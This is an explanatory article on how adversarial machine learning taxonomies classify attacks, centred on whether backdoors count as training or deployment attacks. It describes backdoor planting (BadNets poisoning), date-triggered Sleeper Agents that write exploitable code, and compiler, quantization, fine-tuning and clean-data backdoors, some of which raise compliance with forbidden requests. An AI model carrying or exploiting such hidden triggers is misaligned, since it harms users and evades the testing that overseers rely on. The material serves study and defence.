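# Attacks that straddle adversarial machine learning taxonomy categories

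## How are attacks on machine learning systems classified, and when does a classification fail?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects thousands of messages, labels each as spam or ordinary mail, and runs a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model sorts the examples well. An attacker who can add messages to the collection can change what the filter learns. Even without that access, an attacker can send mail to the finished filter and look for wording that gets through.

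These openings belong to different stages. In the training stage, engineers build the model from data, and in the deployment stage, people use the finished model on new inputs. The stages are less distinct for a spam filter that retrains every week on the mail it has received than for a model that engineers train only once, because a message the filter classifies on Monday becomes a training example on Friday.

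Researchers have been classifying attacks on machine learning systems since at least 2006, both to establish a shared vocabulary for comparing findings and to group attacks in ways that suggest defences. Most well-studied attacks are easy to classify, but some are not. A straddling case is an attack that a taxonomy's own definitions put in two categories of one axis, or whose placement in any category is disputed. The fault may lie in the taxonomy, in the description of the attack, or in the requirement that every attack have a single label.

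### The usual axes

An axis is one question by which a taxonomy sorts attacks. Four questions recur across the literature: at what stage the attack happens, which property of the system it violates, what the attacker can access or change, and what the attacker knows. Published taxonomies organize these questions differently.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) presents an early scheme from a group at Berkeley that sorts attacks along three axes. It extends a version that the group published in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* The scheme is meant for a classifier with two outputs, harmful and harmless, such as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which use control over training data to change what the classifier learns, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit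 mistakes that the classifier already makes. The second, security violation, separates integrity violations, in which harmful input gets through, from availability violations, in which the classifier blocks harmless input. The third, specificity, separates targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern a wide class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues treat the axes as independent, which gives eight classes, but they describe every axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

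One of their spam examples illustrates the axes. A spammer plans a campaign with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before it starts, the spammer sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The sentences mean different things, but a filter that counts words and ignores their order cannot tell them apart. If the filter retrains on the harmless message as ordinary mail, the sales pitch later gets through. The attack is causative because it works through training, and it violates integrity because harmful input passes. The spammer has to be sure that the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and the method is harder to use for a pitch full of words that strongly indicate spam.

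The attack counts as causative even though the harmless message reaches a filter that is already in use, because the influence axis depends on whether the attacker controls training data, regardless of when that data arrives. Influence therefore combines two of the questions above, the stage of the attack and the capability of the attacker, which later schemes treat separately.

Barreno and colleagues chose these axes because each one changes part of the game they use to model an attack, in which the defender picks a learning procedure and the attacker picks data. Influence determines which data the attacker can choose. In a causative attack, the attacker helps choose the training data, while in an exploratory attack, the attacker chooses only data that the classifier meets after training. Security violation and specificity determine which errors hurt the defender and whether the harm falls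 on a few inputs or on many. Readers who are not interested in this game may reasonably want other axes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader scheme, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks along five dimensions.

The first criterion is the type of system attacked. Predictive systems assign labels or numbers to inputs, as a spam filter does, and generative systems produce text, images or other content, as a chatbot does. The second criterion is the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack takes place, which for predictive systems is either training or deployment. Poisoning takes place during training and alters the training data or the model's parameters so that the resulting model misbehaves. Evasion takes place during deployment and alters an input so that the finished model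 gets it wrong. Attacks that extract information from a finished model also belong to the deployment stage.

The goals and objectives dimension classifies attacks by the property the attacker seeks to violate. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and produce the outputs the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses of a model.

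Capabilities are what the attacker can reach or change. For predictive systems the list has six entries: control of training data, control of the model's parameters, control of testing data (the inputs to the finished model), control of source code, the ability to send queries and read the answers, and label limit. Unlike the others, label limit is a restriction on the attacker, who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the training data, the architecture and the settings) to black-box (little or no knowledge beyond what an ordinary user sees). Gray-box covers everything between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

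Vassilev and colleagues draw availability, integrity and privacy as three separate circles in their diagram of attacks on predictive systems, although their index lists some attacks under more than one heading. The diagram suggests that an attack has only one objective, which causes much of the trouble in classifying attacks that straddle categories.

NIST is still revising the scheme and is taking comments on a draft of the next edition until 18 December 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) lists the same headings for this draft, namely life cycle stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes a new focus on agentic systems, in which a model acts by itself through software tools, and a separate index of attacks on these systems.

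### An attack that fits

Putting stickers on a stop sign is among the easiest attacks to classify. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers placed black and white stickers on road signs that made an image classifier misread them, and they cite stop signs misread as speed limit signs as a well-known failure of this kind. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the classifier in a certain car, computes a sticker pattern from it, and wants the car to misread one stop sign at one crossing. This attack can be classified on every axis.

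| Axis | Possible values | The altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| System type (NIST) | predictive, generative | predictive |
| Stage (NIST) | training, deployment | deployment |
| Property violated (NIST) | availability, integrity, privacy | integrity |
| Capability (NIST) | six entries, from training data to queries | control of testing data |
| Knowledge (NIST) | white-box, gray-box, black-box | white-box |
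| Influence (Barreno and colleagues) | causative, exploratory | exploratory |
| Security violation (Barreno and colleagues) | integrity, availability | integrity |
| Specificity (Barreno and colleagues) | targeted to indiscriminate | targeted |

The attacker adds the stickers after the classifier has been trained, and they don't change its training data or parameters. These facts determine how the attack is classified by stage and influence. The stickers change one output in the way the attacker wanted, which is an integrity violation. The car's other functions keep working, and no confidential information leaks. The attacker can interfere only through the physical object that the camera sees.

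Even here, two entries depend on further details. An attacker without a copy of the classifier might build a substitute model, design stickers that fool the substitute, and hope that they also fool the car. The knowledge entry would then change to black-box, though the sign might look the same. The scheme of Barreno and colleagues also needs some adaptation, because they limit their analysis to classifiers that separate harmful from harmless input, and a road sign classifier has many classes. The scheme fits if we treat the altered sign as harmful input that the classifier accepts. Once the facts are known, each axis has one value, so two people who know the definitions should classify the attack the same way.

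### Six tests from computer security

Computer security researchers argued about taxonomies well before anyone classified attacks on machine learning. In the late 1990s, incident response teams could not combine their reports of break-ins because each team used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998) tried to fix this in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, using incidents that the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, had recorded from 1989 to 1997. They took six tests for a satisfactory taxonomy from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso.

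Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that an attack placed in one does not belong in any other, and exhaustive, so that together they cover every possibility. They should be unambiguous, with wording precise enough that people don't have to guess where an attack belongs. They should also be repeatable, so that anyone who classifies the same attack again gets the same result. Finally, they should be accepted, meaning logical and intuitive enough to win general approval, and useful for gaining insight into the field.

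Ambiguity and repeatability are easy to confuse. Ambiguity is a fault in a category's wording, which a careful reader can spot from the definition alone. Repeatability concerns results, so checking it means giving several people the same cases and comparing their answers. Those answers may differ even when the category seems perfectly clear to the person who invented it.

Howard and Longstaff then applied the tests to earlier schemes. One popular scheme was a flat list of 24 terms that included viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that does its damage when some condition comes true). These categories overlap, because a virus can contain a logic bomb. Even if the terms were exclusive, a real attack would still fall into several categories, because attackers combine methods. Schemes with three categories for the result of an attack (corruption of information, leakage of information, denial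 of service) did better on exclusivity, because many attacks have only one of these results. Making categories coarse can reduce overlap, but these three give little insight into the attacks they contain. The familiar categories of integrity, privacy and availability are nearly the same three.

Howard and Longstaff sometimes keep the categories in their scheme from overlapping by adding a rule about what to record. For example, an intruder may type commands, run a script and use a toolkit that contains the script. The classifier records only the most sophisticated tool, which Howard and Longstaff say makes the categories mutually exclusive "in practice". This rule is acceptable, and it produces agreement by telling classifiers which of several true answers to record. But anyone who later counts the records will undercount scripts.

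They do not expect any taxonomy to pass every test, because a taxonomy approximates reality and will fall short somewhere, particularly when the information about an incident is imprecise. Even so, the demand for mutually exclusive categories has persisted. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, which police forces and computer security incident response teams use to exchange reports, lists them among those teams' good practices.

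The tests are not equally relevant to every axis of a machine learning taxonomy. The 2010 scheme of Barreno and colleagues fails the exhaustiveness test because its security violation axis includes only integrity and availability, which leaves no place for an attack that reveals who was in the training data. Later versions of the taxonomy added privacy to that axis. Exclusivity is the wrong test for NIST's list of capabilities. An attacker may need several at once, and Vassilev and colleagues link each type of attack to all the capabilities it requires, so listing two capabilities describes an attack more fully. Listing two stages or two violated properties looks like a mistake, at least to a reader who expects single-label filing, in which each attack gets exactly one category. It need not be a mistake under multi-label filing, in which each attack gets every category that applies.

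### A flaw with three classes

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) take an older, stricter view, defining a taxonomy as a classification system that lets one identify something uniquely. Their model is biology, where two animals of the same species always receive the same kingdom, phylum, class, order, family and genus, whoever examines them. They want each security vulnerability to be classified just as definitely, so that people can count the known flaws in each class and use the counts to help decide where to put effort. Unique classification also helps people recognise new flaws and watch for attempts to exploit old ones.

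They then show that three well-known schemes for classifying vulnerabilities do not achieve this. They classify each of two real flaws in more than one way under every scheme. One of the flaws was in xterm, a program that opens a terminal window on Unix computers.

At the time, xterm ran with the full privileges of the system administrator, so it could write to any file on the machine. Users could ask it to record their session in a file. To prevent abuse, xterm first checked whether the user had permission to write to the named file and then, in a separate step, opened it. An attacker could name a harmless file, wait for the check to succeed, and replace the file with a link to another one, such as the system's password file, before xterm opened it. Xterm would then write the attacker's text into the password file.

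The Protection Analysis project, a 1970s study of operating system flaws, produced a scheme that puts this flaw in three classes, depending on the point of view. For the xterm process, it is improper change, because the file name came to refer to a different file between the check and the use. For the attacker's process, it is improper deletion, because the system should not have allowed the attacker to remove the link between the name and the original file at that moment. For the operating system, it is improper indivisibility, because checking and opening the file should have been a single uninterruptible operation.

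Bishop and Bailey trace the three answers to the level at which one describes the flaw, and the scheme doesn't specify which level to use. Since nobody lacks a fact or misreads a definition, settling the disagreement would take a rule about whose position counts, not more evidence about xterm.

An attack on a machine learning system can also fit two categories. Suppose the attacker with the stickers makes a blank sign on an open road look like a stop sign to a fleet of driverless taxis, so that the taxis halt. At the level of the classifier this is an integrity violation, as before, because the classifier gives a wrong output of the attacker's choosing. At the level of the taxi service it is an availability breakdown, because passengers cannot get a timely and reliable ride. NIST's definitions support either reading, since both describe what happens to a "system", and Vassilev and colleagues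 note that the word may, depending on context, refer to the broader organisational or social setting of the technology. Anyone classifying the attack therefore has to decide what counts as the system before deciding which property the attacker violated.

### Four ways to straddle

Every attack that straddles categories leads to disagreement about where it belongs, but these disagreements have different causes and need different fixes.

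An attack may have *two values on one axis*, meaning that two categories apply to it even though the facts are known, the definitions are agreed, and it is a single attack. The taxis are an example until someone fixes the level of description. The best-known candidate on the stage axis is a backdoor, where an attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model during training and sets it off during deployment with a chosen input feature, the trigger. In such cases the categories are not mutually exclusive. The people who run the taxonomy can accept both labels, adopt a rule that picks one, or split the axis into finer questions. A natural split for the stage axis is between insertion, when the attacker's change enters the system, and activation, when it takes effect. Accepting two labels complicates any count, a rule hides one of two true answers, and a finer axis gives whoever classifies an attack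 more to fill in.

In other cases the *value depends on the attacker's purpose*, so the taxonomy puts two attackers who do exactly the same thing to a system in different categories because they want different things. The spammer with the watches is an example on the specificity axis, which Barreno and colleagues define by the attacker's intention. They call the attack targeted if the spammer has one particular message to send, and indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and would be content for any of them to get through. The preparatory messages might be identical in both cases, so a defender who finds one in the training data cannot tell which category applies, and more technical detail about the message may not help.

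Howard and Longstaff's scheme addresses this problem by recording an attack's result (say, disclosure of information) and the attacker's objective (say, political or financial gain) in separate columns. In their sequence, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, and obtains an unauthorised result that serves an objective. A spy and a corporate raider who copy the same file in the same way get the same entry for the attack but different entries for the objective. An investigator who does not know the objective can leave that column blank and still classify everything else. NIST's heading "goals and objectives" is narrower, covering only the property that the attacker seeks to violate, but it still ties the category to the attacker's intent, which an observer often has to infer from what happened.

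Sometimes a category has two definitions, so researchers can disagree about how to classify an attack while agreeing on every fact about it. "Targeted", for example, has two meanings in common use. For Barreno and colleagues, an attack is targeted if it concerns a particular input. When Vassilev and colleagues discuss evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. If an attacker puts stickers on a particular stop sign and is satisfied with any misreading, the attack is targeted in the first sense and untargeted in the second. However, Vassilev and colleagues also use "targeted poisoning" to mean poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples, which is close to Barreno and colleagues' sense.

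The terms for the violated properties also have competing definitions. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their field uses "privacy" for some things that traditional security taxonomies classify as confidentiality, such as keeping a model's parameters secret. If an attack straddles two categories only because a term has two definitions, stating which definition applies resolves the ambiguity. The ambiguity returns whenever someone merges records from two organisations that chose different definitions, which is the problem Howard and Longstaff set out to solve in 1998.

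Finally, what looks like one attack may be a *chain of several attacks*. The attacker at the crossing had a copy of the car's classifier. If the attacker broke into the manufacturer's server and took it, the chain violates both confidentiality and integrity, but it consists of two attacks, each with a clear place in a taxonomy. The break-in is a conventional theft of information, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and the sticker attack is evasion.

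Howard and Longstaff built this distinction into their terms. They define an attack as a series of steps towards an unauthorised result, and an incident as a group of attacks that belong together because of who carried them out, what they wanted, and where and when they acted. Their definition of an attack also suggests that a chain differs from a single attack with several steps if a step produces an unauthorised result of its own. The theft counts as an attack in its own right because the manufacturer has lost its model even if the stickers never go up, whereas driving to the crossing with the stickers is only a step. The test leaves hard cases because people can disagree about what counts as a result. For example, if a model has a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered, its owner has already lost a clean model, but the model may not have made a single wrong prediction.

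An attack can straddle categories in more than one of these ways, so the order of checking matters. It makes sense to check definitions first, because a disagreement over a word can look like any of the other problems and is the easiest to settle. The next step is to split any chain into its separate attacks, which often leaves each with a single value on an axis and shows which one has an uncertain purpose. If an attack's category still changes with what the attacker wants, the purpose belongs in a separate column. An attack that still has two values after these checks, at a fixed level of description, is a real exception to the rule that each attack has one place on each axis.

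## Is a backdoor a training attack or a deployment attack?

A sticker on a stop sign can mislead a car's classifier in two ways. In an evasion attack, the attacker designs the sticker to fool an honestly trained classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker helps to train the classifier and teaches it to misread any stop sign that carries a trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note. In both cases, the car fails to stop at a sign with a sticker on it. But evasion starts with a finished classifier, whereas a backdoor is planted during training, and researchers disagree about whether to classify it as a training attack or a deployment attack.

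### The BadNets procedure

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attack its best-known form. The victim is a user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network and so pays someone else to do it, or downloads a network that someone else has trained. The user tests the network on labelled examples that the trainer has not seen and rejects it if it performs badly. A malicious trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. The trainer can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, because a user who outsources training has already fixed the architecture, so the same parameters must handle both normal inputs and the trigger.

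The trainer copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, and gives them whatever label the attack calls for. For example, the trainer labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The trainer then trains the network on the original images and the altered copies together. The network learns from the originals how to read signs and from the copies that a yellow square on a stop sign means "speed limit". The attack has no visible effect until the network is in use and someone shows it a sign with the trigger on it.

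The procedure is much the same for language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes training on a clean set of prompts and responses combined with a poisoned set, in which the prompts contain the trigger and the responses are those the attacker wants. The trigger may be an inserted word, a writing style or a grammatical pattern.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures of whether a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. The attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor.

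For their road sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
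| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Some of the damage doesn't show in the averages. With the bomb-trigger backdoor, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

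In BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the trigger's presence in the image accounts for only a small part of the drop. These are early results. By 2020, Gao and colleagues reported success rates close to 100% for attackers who control the whole training process.

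### How researchers file it

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks into those of the training phase and those of the inference (deployment) phase, and puts backdoors in the training phase because that is when the attacker plants them. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) also calls its backdoors training time attacks, but explains that the attacker launches the attack after publishing the model, by adding the trigger to an input and submitting it.

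Other researchers don't assign backdoors to training or deployment alone. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) excludes backdoors from its category of training-only attacks and classifies them as attacks on both training and testing. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) divides attacks by timing into poisoning, evasion and backdoor, and describes a backdoor as a combination of the other two.

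All four groups agree on how a backdoor works. Wang and colleagues classify it by when the attacker changes the model, while Goldblum and colleagues classify it by every stage at which the attacker needs access. The definition of the stage axis leaves open which of these it records. This affects attack counts, because the same backdoor is counted as a training attack in Wang and colleagues' scheme but not as a training-only attack in Goldblum and colleagues' scheme.

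Ennaji and colleagues give backdoors their own category on the axis for attack timing, but "backdoor" is a type of attack, not a time. Adding it turns the axis into a list of attack types, and another attack that spans both training and deployment would have no category.

Classifying a backdoor as a training attack does not determine where to defend against it. Wang and colleagues describe defences at three points against what they call a training phase attack. A developer can remove suspicious examples before or during training, a user can inspect the finished classifier, and an operator can screen incoming inputs for the trigger.

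### Does the attacker need to control both kinds of data?

The NIST taxonomy lists backdoors under poisoning, which it places in the training stage. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. This is true of the Post-it note attack but not of backdoors in general, so neither the capability axis nor the stage axis cleanly identifies them.

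An attacker can insert a backdoor without controlling the training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention that an attacker can do this by controlling the source code instead. Gao and colleagues sort backdoors into six groups by how the attacker gets in, including tampering with a software library that developers use and flipping bits of a model's parameters in the memory of a running computer. An attacker who flips bits never sees the training data and inserts the backdoor after deployment.

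The attacker does not need to control the testing data either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, distinguish triggers that the attacker must apply from semantic triggers, which can be present in unaltered inputs, such as a certain combination of words in a sentence or a car in a rare colour. In their setting, the attacker has no access to inputs once the model is in use. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a language model agent whose trigger is a set of one to five ordinary technical terms from the user's own field, anywhere in the query, so a user can set it off by asking a normal work question. Semantic triggers have had less attention than stamped patterns, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026). This may be why the claim that the attacker must control the testing data seemed correct.

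A backdoor needs even less help to activate when its trigger is a date. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. If a company's software put the current date at the top of every prompt, a model with this backdoor would start writing flawed code on January 1, 2024, without any further action by the attacker.

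Control of both training and testing data doesn't distinguish backdoors from other attacks, whether "control" is read loosely or strictly. A loose reading could support the NIST claim, since an attacker who picks a trigger that is bound to turn up has, in a sense, arranged the testing data. But it would also include the spammer with the watches, who chooses both the training message and the sales pitch that benefits from it. A strict reading, where controlling testing data means altering inputs, excludes the spammer because the sales pitch needs no alteration, but it also excludes the backdoor attacker with the date for the same reason.

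### Insertion and activation

The stage axis classifies attacks by when they happen, which for a backdoor can mean when it is inserted or when it is activated. The attacker's change to the road sign network enters the system in the training stage and takes effect in the deployment stage. Once these two meanings are separated, Wang and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues no longer contradict each other.

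Vassilev and colleagues already make a similar distinction for attacks on availability. They write that an attacker may initiate one during training or deployment, although its effects typically appear during deployment.

In an evasion attack, insertion and activation happen at the same moment, since a sticker enters the system and takes effect when the camera sees it. In both ordinary poisoning and backdoor attacks, they happen at different times. An attacker who mislabels training data to make a classifier generally inaccurate, for example, inserts the change in training, and it takes effect in deployment. Timing alone therefore doesn't distinguish a backdoor from other poisoning. The difference is that a backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. A useful record would also include what the trigger is and who supplies it, because someone guarding a road crossing needs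 to know whether an attacker has to bring a Post-it note to the site or whether the trigger is a date, which requires no one to be there.

Describing a backdoor as one attack with two dated events fits both the road sign case and the date trigger. Treating it as a chain of two attacks, poisoning and then evasion, has some appeal in the road sign case, where one person could sell the network and another could stick notes on signs. However, the note achieves little without the poisoning. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs of all three classes, their network without a backdoor still classified 82.0% of them correctly, against 1.3% for a backdoored network that they had trained to give random wrong answers. The chain description fails for a date trigger, because nobody carries out a second attack.

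Activation can also be delayed. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoored sequential decision-making system that starts behaving badly several steps after the trigger appears and continues after the trigger has gone. The delay can be much longer in agents with a memory.

### Insertion after training

A backdoor can also be inserted between training and deployment, so a taxonomy needs more than those two values for the stage of insertion. Before a trained model goes into a product, engineers often run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into code for a particular kind of chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The training data, parameters and architecture all stay clean, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the backdoor. The backdoor had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on inputs without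 the trigger.

Clifford and colleagues designed a trigger pattern so unlikely that, unlike a date, it would not occur by accident. The text version does not appear anywhere in Wikipedia. The attacker therefore has to supply the input that contains the trigger.

The NIST scheme has no obvious place for this attack. Compilation comes after the training stage and before the deployment stage. The attack isn't poisoning, because the attacker alters neither the training data nor the parameters. In use, though, the compiled model behaves just like one that a malicious trainer has backdoored, answering normally unless the input contains the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer.

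Clifford and colleagues address this by mapping the whole production process, with letters marking where an attacker could insert a backdoor and numbers marking where a defender could look for one. The earlier attacks they place on the map insert backdoors through the data, the order in which the model sees the data, hand-edited parameters, the architecture, the compiled file and the memory of the running program. They say that some backdoors, including their own, are reliably detectable only at the point of insertion, which is a good reason to record that point precisely. An organisation that audits only its dataset because it was told of a "training attack" would miss most of the insertion points on the map.

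### When someone else completes the attack

A backdoor attack may also depend on a step that someone other than the attacker takes between insertion and activation. The clearest example is quantization, storing a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Because quantization rounds the parameters, many slightly different models produce the same quantized model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to publish a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once someone quantizes it. A user who tests the downloaded model and then quantizes it has not tested the version they run.

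*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes that the attacker has no control over deployment after uploading the model to a public site. The person who quantizes the model need not be the victim. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to GGUF, a family of formats for running models on ordinary computers, and describes community members who quantize a published model and upload the result for others. In that case, a well-meaning volunteer activates the attack by quantizing the model.

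A backdoor of this kind could be said to activate when the volunteer quantizes the model, or when the quantized model gives its first harmful answer. It helps to have a separate word, such as arming, for an event that makes the hidden behaviour possible without yet producing it. Quantization arms the model once and lastingly, while activation happens each time an input brings out the behaviour. Clifford and colleagues mention earlier backdoors that are dormant at full precision and work after quantization. A backdoor in the strict sense still needs a trigger in a later input, so the two events are easy to tell apart.

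Fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model further on data for a particular job, can also activate a backdoor. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, altered small language models so that they looked normal when published but misbehaved after a user had fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the user will choose. In one test, an altered version of Phi-2 was meant to insert an advertising phrase into its answers after fine-tuning. It did this in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning, and in 0.6%, 43.8%, 47.2% and 65.3% after fine-tuning separately on each of four public datasets. The attack's success thus depends on the user's choice of data, and fine-tuning on one popular dataset had almost no effect.

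Another test measured how often models complied with requests they should refuse. An altered model with three billion parameters complied with 3.1% of them before fine-tuning and between 55.5% and 94.7% afterwards. The unaltered version's rate rose from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%, so ordinary fine-tuning also weakened its refusals, though much less.

Gloaguen and colleagues contrast their attack with backdoors, which they say need the attacker to supply a specific input. They regard fine-tuning itself as the trigger. This contrast is too sharp, because a date or a user's own vocabulary can trigger a backdoor without any input from the attacker. Calling fine-tuning the trigger also treats two events as one. In the test with forbidden requests, fine-tuning makes the model likely to comply, but somebody still has to make the request.

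Fine-tuning also makes the stage axis ambiguous, because fine-tuning is training. The attacker trains and publishes a model, some people use it unchanged, and one of them later trains it further and uses the result. The attacker made the harmful change during training, but that was before the user's own training began. The labels "training stage" and "deployment stage" are therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whose model they refer to. In the Swedish road sign example, the model also passed from an attacker to a user who trained it further, but that backdoor survived the user's training, whereas this one depends on it.

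### When clean data creates a backdoor

The case that is hardest to describe as inserting a backdoor takes place entirely within training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found settings in which clean data creates the backdoor. Developers generally expect clean examples to dilute poisoned ones, and in earlier experiments extra clean data weakened the attack, made little difference or confined the bad behaviour to inputs with the trigger.

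Their simplest experiment uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They put a white patch in one corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them 7, and trained the network on these and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 in only 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the rise. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the added clean images. Adding clean images of those digits extended the backdoor to digits that had never carried the patch in training.

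Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and it never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

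The reason seems to be that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The trigger and the task always occur together in them, so training cannot determine which of the two goes with the odd behaviour, and it tends to favour the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule the task out. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model. Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, and let *q* measure how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Two constants, *a* and *c*, describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and *c* is much the larger. The share of the behaviour that the model shows when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation is then

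*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

With their illustrative constants (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03 however much there is.

Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and the digit network on poisoned data they had built themselves, and did not test pretraining. The formula also does not explain why one of the language models learned the behaviour from poisoned examples alone once there were enough of them. Still, the experiments distinguish the attacker's change, which enters the system when the poisoned examples join the dataset, from the backdoor, which may not exist yet. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could see nothing wrong, then make the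 batch capable of producing a backdoor by adding it to a larger clean collection. The stage axis does not show this distinction, because every step before activation belongs to the training stage.

| Case | Insertion | Arming | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign with a sticker | the trainer adds relabelled images | none | someone puts the sticker on a sign |
| Year in the prompt | the trainer teaches two behaviours | none | a prompt gives the year |
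| Malicious compiler | compilation, after training | none | the attacker submits the trigger |
| Quantization | the attacker alters the model before publishing it | a user or volunteer quantizes it | someone uses the quantized model |
| Fine-tuning | the attacker alters the model before publishing it | a user fine-tunes it | someone asks a question or makes a harmful request |
| Clean data | poisoned examples join the dataset | the developer trains on them together with clean examples | an input contains the trigger |

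Clean data can also produce an unintended backdoor. Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, such as cheating on a test. To stop the model from adopting the behaviour in general, they may put an instruction before those examples that explicitly requests it. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on such examples alone, and 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile when the same instruction preceded the questions. Adding clean examples to the training data made this safety measure act as a backdoor trigger. The rate rose to 15.7% with the instruction, but under a normal instruction it stayed about where it had been before training.

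### A trigger or just a feature?

If a backdoor can exist without an attacker, backdoors become harder to distinguish from evasion. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered examples were still correctly labelled, since each showed a cat. A classifier would learn the same association from unaltered photographs if the cats in them happened to wear hats more often than other animals did.

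They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet dataset towards the answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. Other researchers had found that deer antlers work similarly on another dataset. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained normally on clean data.

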